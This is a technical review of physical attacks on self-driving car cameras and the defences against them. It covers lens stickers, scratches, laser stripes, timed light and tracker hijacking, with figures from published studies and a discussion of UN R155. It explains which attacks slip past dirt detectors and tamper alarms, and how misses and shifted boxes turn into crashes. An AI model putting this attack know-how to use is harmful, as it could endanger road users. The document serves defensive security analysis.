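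A translucent sticker is harder to detect than mud because most of the changing scene shows through it. In the alpha-blending formula, a dot of opacity α and colour γ multiplies the scene behind it by 1 − α and adds a fixed amount, α · γ. Over many frames, the pixel's values therefore spread only 1 − α times as widely as they would through clean glass. If the standard deviation is 50 without a dot, it is 35 behind the centre of a dot with an opacity of 0.3. Measuring a standard deviation to within about 5% takes about 200 unrelated frames, or a little over three minutes at one frame per second, which should be enough to show a 30% drop clearly.

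Once the software knows α and γ, it can reverse the formula:

x = (I − α · γ) / (1 − α)

where I is the recorded value and x the value without the dot. In the earlier example, a red dot turned a light grey pixel into (0.83, 0.59, 0.59). Subtracting 0.3 times the dot's colour leaves 0.56 in each channel, and dividing by 0.7 gives back the original 0.8. The division also makes the sensor noise about 43% stronger, and at an opacity of 0.9 it would make it ten times stronger. If the software wrongly found a mark on a clean lens, it would distort a good picture.

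This calculation simplifies the conditions on a real road. The sky varies less than the traffic below it, with or without a sticker, so the software would need a separate baseline for each part of the picture. A security camera on a wall films a scene that hardly moves, so the software could compare a current picture with one taken before the sticker was attached, provided the view and the light were similar.

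Methods that look for fixed edges might miss the dots. The 2018 patent *STATIC SOILING DETECTION AND CORRECTION* describes comparing neighbouring pixels and filtering the differences over time, so that permanent edges stand out from passing ones. But the dot in the example fades out so gradually that brightness changes by less than 1% of the full range from one pixel to the next.

Zolfi and colleagues suggested anomaly detection and active checks of the sensor as defences against their patch, and left both to later research.

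### Detectors of dirty or covered lenses

Car makers already have a reason to look for marks on the lens, since mud and rain are far more common than attackers. *SoilingNet* (2019) explains that a car warned of a dirty lens can start a cleaning system, give less weight to the network's output, or rely on the parts of the picture that are still clean. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a sensor system for automated driving, shows why such warnings are needed. A detector's AP, averaged over all classes, fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened.

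Recent dirt detectors label every pixel. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained nine networks to classify pixels as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best got 94.0% right. An earlier method that labelled small tiles got 87.4%, but on a different set of pictures.

That 94.0% may be a poor measure of how well a detector finds faint stickers. Transparent dirt covers only about 12% of the pixels in the collection, so a detector could mislabel all of it and still score about 88%. People also label transparent dirt less consistently than any other category. Beránek and colleagues found obvious labelling errors in 685 pictures, and in about 1,375 others the same kind of dirt was labelled differently from picture to picture. The original split also put nearly identical frames from the same scene in both the training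 and test sets, which would make a detector look better than it is. Beránek and colleagues corrected the split before running their own tests.

Tamper alarms on security cameras mostly detect larger changes. One by Ma and colleagues tracks the picture's average brightness and its texture, meaning the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It reports a covered lens when the texture falls below 45% of its usual level and the brightness has also changed moderately. The alarm excludes frames that set it off from its record of usual levels, so a cover left in place can't gradually come to count as normal.

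A lens sticker would almost certainly not trigger this alarm. A dot with a peak opacity of 0.3 leaves at least 70% of the contrast behind it, and much of the picture has no dot over it. Ma and colleagues say their method cannot detect subtle partial covers.

Making the alarm more sensitive also produces more false alarms. In the main test, the method caught 71% of simulated covers and scene changes, with false alarms in 7% of the harmless sequences. A simple comparison with a clean reference frame caught 99%, but raised false alarms in 66% of the harmless sequences. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023) found a similar trade-off. In that survey, the method with the fewest false alarms caught only 20% of all tampering.

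Stickers disguised as mud might be easier to deal with than plain ones, because a dirt detector could flag them and trigger a wash. If the marks remained after the wash, that would be a good reason for the car to display an inspection alert.

### Cleaning up the streaks from a scratch

A scratch is harder to find over time than a sticker, since its streak appears only when a bright light is in the right place and then moves with the light. Software could instead try to remove the streak from each picture. He and colleagues tested this approach on the md4all depth network, using six existing programs that were not made for scratches. Two remove flare, two brighten dark pictures, one reduces noise and one increases contrast.

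The table shows how far a scratch designed to make vehicles seem farther away still shifted their distances at night.

| Program | Remaining shift | Reported cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | |
| Flare7K++ (flare) | 21.5% | About 155 ms more per frame |
| MFDNet (flare) | 19.6% | About 35 ms more per frame, erases real lights |
| Zero-DCE (brightening) | 22.6% | Not stated |
| Retinexformer (brightening) | 15.9% | Clean estimates move 7.8% farther away |
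| NAFNet (noise) | 22.2% | Not stated |
| CLAHE (contrast) | 16.9% | Scratches that pull vehicles nearer work better |

Retinexformer seems to do best only if its effect on clean pictures is ignored. It makes vehicles appear 7.8% farther away even without the scratch, and the scratch adds another 15.9%. The total of 23.7% is slightly more than the shift the scratch caused without Retinexformer. CLAHE reduced the shift in one direction but increased it from 32.4% to 37.8% in the other.

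Flare removal did much better by day, when it left only 30% to 45% of the shift. At night it has to distinguish streaks from headlights, and both are bright. Flare7K++ left parts of the streaks behind, while MFDNet also removed the vehicle's headlights and a nearby lamp, which made the vehicle less distinct. Both methods are also slow. The depth network alone takes 14.6 milliseconds per frame, and adding MFDNet brings the total to about 50 milliseconds, too slow on the same hardware to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames per second.

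He and colleagues conclude that a good defence probably has to inspect the optics. One possibility, which they did not test, is to collect streaks over many nights. The centre of each streak lies on the line of the scratch, so streaks from enough headlights should reveal the line, even though no single picture shows it.

### Training the network on attacked pictures

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures paired with the right answers, so that it learns to ignore the disturbance. He and colleagues did this with md4all, adding simulated streaks to about half of its training pictures. They then let the attacker design new scratches against the retrained network.

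| Time | Network | Error without a scratch | Shift when aiming nearer | Shift when aiming farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Original | +6.6% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| Day | Retrained | +4.5% | −13.5% | +11.4% |
| Night | Original | +13.9% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| Night | Retrained | +19.8% | −33.5% | +20.2% |

By day, the retrained network was slightly better on clean pictures and a little harder to attack. At night it was less accurate on clean pictures than the original, and would put a car 20 metres away at about 24.0 metres, compared with 22.8 for the original. With a scratch that makes vehicles seem farther away, the estimate rises to 28.0 metres for the retrained network and 27.4 for the original, so the retrained network has the larger error despite its smaller shift in the table.

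The training streaks came from random scratches. Using the most harmful examples the trainer could find, as adversarial training often does, might have worked better but would have taken far more computing. Hu and Shi's retraining on tinted photographs looked much more successful, but their result may partly reflect memorisation. For laser stripes, Köhler and colleagues trained only the alarm, not the object detector.

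The scratches in He and colleagues' reported results were all designed against the retrained network, which also gives the attacker an advantage that may not last. If the manufacturer updates the network after a lens is scratched, the old scratch has to work on a network it was not designed for, unless the attacker gets to the camera again. We don't know how much such an update would help a car whose lens is already scratched.

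## Does a corrupted frame lead to a wrong action?

A single corrupted frame rarely leads to a wrong action. The error usually has to last for many frames, go uncorrected by other sensors and involve something close to the car. When Köhler and colleagues added their laser stripes to a driving simulation, the car hit a crossing pedestrian in 47% or 67% of runs, depending on the object detector, compared with 5% without the attack. But the simulated car relied only on its camera to detect obstacles.

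### From one picture to the brakes

A self-driving system passes each detection through several more programs before the car reacts. A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and estimates its speed. A prediction program estimates where the object will go next, a planner chooses the car's path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. If the car has lidar or radar, the system also combines their data with the camera's (sensor fusion).

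Trackers are built to tolerate occasional detector mistakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design with two thresholds. The tracker starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a much longer run of misses. At 30 frames per second, the recommended values are 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and 60 frames (2 seconds).

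### What the tracker does to an error rate

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss an object in a certain share of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. If an event has probability q in each frame, the average number of frames until it has happened k times in a row is

(1/qᵏ − 1) / (1 − q)

If the detector misses the object in 50% of frames, it takes an average of (64 − 1)/0.5 = 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, to detect the object six times in a row. The table gives the averages for four miss rates.

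| Frames in which the detector misses the object | Time until the tracker drops an object it is following | Time until it starts following a new object |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically never | 0.3 seconds |
| 50% | Over 2 billion years | 4.2 seconds |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| 98% | 4 seconds | 17 years |

Missed detections therefore affect objects the tracker already follows far less than new ones. A 50% miss rate has no effect on an established track, but it delays the track of a new object, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, by about four seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 58 metres in that time.

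Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack has to succeed in more than 98% of frames to erase an object from the tracker's output. This threshold applies only to objects the tracker already follows, and it depends on how the errors are spread over time.

### Errors that persist

Real errors are correlated, because consecutive frames look almost the same. Suppose the detector misses the object in half of all frames, but each frame has a 98% chance of giving the same result as the one before. The misses then come in runs that average 50 frames, and about 30% of those runs reach 60. The tracker therefore drops the object about once every 11 seconds, compared with once every two billion years in the table, which assumes the same miss rate but independent errors.

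An average success rate can be a poor measure of the danger because it doesn't show whether errors persist from frame to frame. Errors from a sticker are more likely to persist than errors from stripes that roll through the picture. GhostStripe's road tests measured how steady the wrong label was, but most of the other studies report only the share of frames or objects affected.

### When a few frames are enough

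An attacker who can move a detection needs far fewer frames than one who can only remove it. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. In each new frame, the tracker predicts where an object should be and matches it to a detected box that overlaps the prediction. The attack removes the real box and creates a false one, shifted as far as possible without breaking the match. If the match succeeds, the tracker registers the shift as sideways motion.

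When the attack stops, the old track may be too far from the real object to match it. The old track can then continue in the wrong direction for up to 2 seconds, while the real object has no track for 0.2 seconds. The false track could make a parked car seem to pull out in front of the vehicle and cause an emergency stop. The 0.2-second gap is less worrying, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels less than 3 metres in that time.

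In tests on 20 recorded driving clips, hijacking took two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three. Attacks that only erased the detection succeeded at most 25% of the time with three frames. Hijacking requires control over where the false box appears. Jia and colleagues got this control by altering a patch on the target vehicle, but laser stripes that land in random places don't provide it.

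Changing an object's label can also disrupt its tracking. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle" in a recorded scene. After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's track and started a new one for a motorcycle, with too little history to predict the vehicle's motion. An unstable label weakens an attack on a traffic sign, but with a moving vehicle the instability itself may cause the harm. The researchers changed the labels directly in the software, so they did not show that a camera attack could produce this sequence.

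### Mapping the path from sensor to road

The label experiment is part of a larger review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues represent each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are the attack, the errors it causes inside the system and the physical result, such as a collision. Each link specifies the conditions under which the error passes to the next node.

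The nodes also have ratings for precision, which is how well the attacker controls the error, and continuity, which is how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame. Other ratings cover the error's size, whether it changes over time, whether the victim is moving and how close the effect is to the victim. Simple rules connect the ratings. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity. An error in predicted motion requires high continuity, and a collision or sudden braking requires an error close to the vehicle.

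The review covers twelve categories of camera attack. They include false objects, hidden objects, wrong labels, misread signs and lights, and errors in tracking, lane detection, distance and the vehicle's own position. Two further categories use sound against cameras. These are some of the paths and the conditions on them:

| Attack | Possible result | Conditions along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that hides an object | Collision | Misses in nearly every frame, object close, no other sensor used for detection |
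| Misread traffic sign, including GhostStripe | Broken traffic rule | Suitable traffic situation, no map data showing the sign |
| Laser that changes a traffic light's colour | Broken traffic rule | Steady error at a traffic light |
| Projected patch that slows detection | Collision | Dark surroundings, camera dominates fusion, suitable traffic situation |
| Sound that blurs the picture | Depends on the false objects it creates | Camera dominates fusion |

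Planning software can also stop an error from causing a wrong action. Apollo smooths the recorded paths of objects before predicting their motion, and may skip the prediction for an object that is hardly moving. A small shift in a parked car's position might therefore have no effect on Apollo, even if it causes errors in a prediction network tested on its own.

The graphs don't include a mark on the lens as a starting point, but the same rules can be applied to one. In their webcam test, Zolfi and colleagues' sticker hid 42% of stop signs, which gives it medium continuity at most. The review's path from a hidden object to a collision requires high continuity, so the attack would fail unless the misses came in long runs. The 90% rule doesn't account for such runs. In the worked example, independent misses in 90% of frames took three minutes to erase a track, while misses in 50% of frames erased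 it in seconds when they came in runs.

Some ratings also seem generous. The review rates the continuity of misread signs as high, but the targeted version of GhostStripe produced the attacker's chosen label in 83% of frames, which would be medium under the 90% rule. The rating covers five papers, so it may fit the others better.

Fifteen specialists each checked the graphs for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represent uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding what could stop an attack, but they can't give the probability of a crash.

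### How often researchers test sensor fusion

Fusion can combine the sensors' data early, before the system looks for objects, or late, when each sensor has its own list of detections. In late fusion, the system might match a lidar box to a camera box if the two overlap enough in the picture. If the system keeps unmatched boxes, it can still detect a pedestrian from the lidar data when the camera misses them. If it requires both sensors to agree, one corrupted camera can make it discard the lidar detection.

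Researchers seldom test whether a corrupted frame leads to a wrong action. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed, only four were tested on a system with sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 papers in *The Next Frontier in AV Security* and found a similar gap. Seven of the papers attacked systems with fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests.

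In their review, Khan and colleagues sort attacks into 20 methods by sensor, means of attack and the part of the perception system affected. This shows where research is missing, but not how each error affects the car's behaviour. They also found that many papers recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

Khan and colleagues then simulated an attack on a camera and a lidar together. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a road photograph and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene.

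This is weak evidence about camera attacks. The pasted picture showed a real pedestrian, so the simulation assumed that an infrared laser could produce an equally convincing image. The researchers call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it among networks that process lidar points. They altered the camera and lidar data only together, so the false lidar points alone may have been enough. They also give no success rate over many scenes and did not include tracking or planning.

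### Laser stripes in a driving simulation

Köhler and colleagues tested how their laser attack affected a simulated car's movements, using the CARLA driving simulator and Pylot, an open-source self-driving system. The car had a wide-angle camera for lanes and objects, a telephoto camera for traffic lights, a lidar for locating itself, and GPS for the route. The researchers added recorded stripes only to the wide-angle camera's pictures, using the longest flashes and the cloudy-day exposure, the combination that had hidden the most objects in their earlier tests.

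A pedestrian crossed the road ahead of the car in one scenario and a cyclist in the other. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | Object detector | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |

(Köhler and colleagues call the cyclist results under attack "safety infractions". They also say they ran each scenario 50 times without the attack, but 5% and 15% of 50 are not whole numbers, so the number of runs behind these figures is unclear.)

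Without the attack, the car slowed as soon as the pedestrian or cyclist started to move, but under attack it braked noticeably later. A tracker that is slow to start following a new object could explain the delay, but Köhler and colleagues did not examine which part of the system caused it.

The cyclist results also show why scores for individual frames can mislead. The stripes had hidden far fewer objects from Faster R-CNN than from SSD, yet the car using Faster R-CNN did much worse in this scenario, probably because the timing of the misses mattered more than their number.

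The large increase in collisions is good evidence that laser stripes can affect a whole driving system, not just a detector's scores. This evidence applies to a car that doesn't use its lidar to detect obstacles, in two situations that leave little time to brake. A system that used its lidar to detect the pedestrian might have stopped in time.

### What the attacker has to do

The attacks also differ in how long the attacker must be present, which affects the chance that an error coincides with a dangerous situation.

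| Attack | Access to the camera | Knowledge | What it takes to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens sticker | A moment to attach it | A network to design it on, which may differ from the victim's | Nothing, until someone removes it |
| Scratched cover | Time to engrave the cover | Approximate camera specifications and a substitute network | A bright light in the right place |
| Extra lens | Someone has to place it in front of the camera | None about the network | The lens has to stay there |
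| Laser stripes | None | Camera specifications help but aren't essential | Line of sight, steady aim and enough power |
| GhostStripe without a sensor in the car | None | Camera optics, frame rate and likely exposure | A lamp at the sign and a way to measure the car's distance |
| Pulsed light against HDR fusion | None | Exact timing not needed | A lamp nearby, in dim surroundings |

A sticker or scratch gives the attacker many chances. If each encounter with another road user had a 0.1% chance of ending in a dangerous error, 1,000 independent encounters would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. But the attacker can't choose when the error happens, and someone may notice the mark on any journey.

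An attacker with a light can wait for a particular moment, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road. But the light has to work then, and someone may see the lamp or its operator. An automatic lamp could run unattended, but it would still have to stay at the site.

### Recorded incidents

Outside the laboratory, people have aimed lasers at cameras. Köhler and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper report on protesters in Hong Kong who used lasers to avoid facial recognition cameras. They give this as an example of blinding, which is different from a rolling-shutter attack.

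The best-known cases involving vehicles are demonstrations by researchers, including the coloured films on a Tesla's camera, GhostStripe's road tests and the pulsed lamp pointed at an OpenPilot device in a parked car. Mud on a lens and bands from an ordinary LED lamp can produce similar errors, but they are accidental faults.

Khan and colleagues write that US regulators received 617 reports of crashes involving autonomous vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total doesn't show whether anyone had interfered with a sensor. Neither their review nor the one by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes a crash caused by a deliberate mark on a lens or by timed light. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a scratch looks like wear and the stripes from timed light leave no trace unless the car saves its pictures.

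### What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes rules that many countries use to approve new vehicle models. Its cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type, put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval. The approval authority must check the documents, test a vehicle and refuse approval if the manufacturer has not met these requirements.

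Under UN R155, manufacturers must consider the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant ones. The annex mentions manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor, not a light or sticker used on a camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, the countries present voted unanimously in June 2023 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing threats.

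The rules apply less clearly to a mark on the glass. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a scratched cover is ordinary damage, while an approval authority could reply that the scratch is a way to manipulate an electronic camera. The regulation leaves the choice of protection largely to the manufacturer's risk assessment and sets no maximum error rate for cameras under attack.

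Manufacturers have to keep monitoring for attacks after the cars are sold, including through vehicle data and logs, and provide data that helps investigators analyse them. After a camera attack, a log that records only detected objects might show that a pedestrian was detected late, but not why. Investigators would probably need some of the original pictures as well. The regulation also requires manufacturers to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers when using vehicle data.
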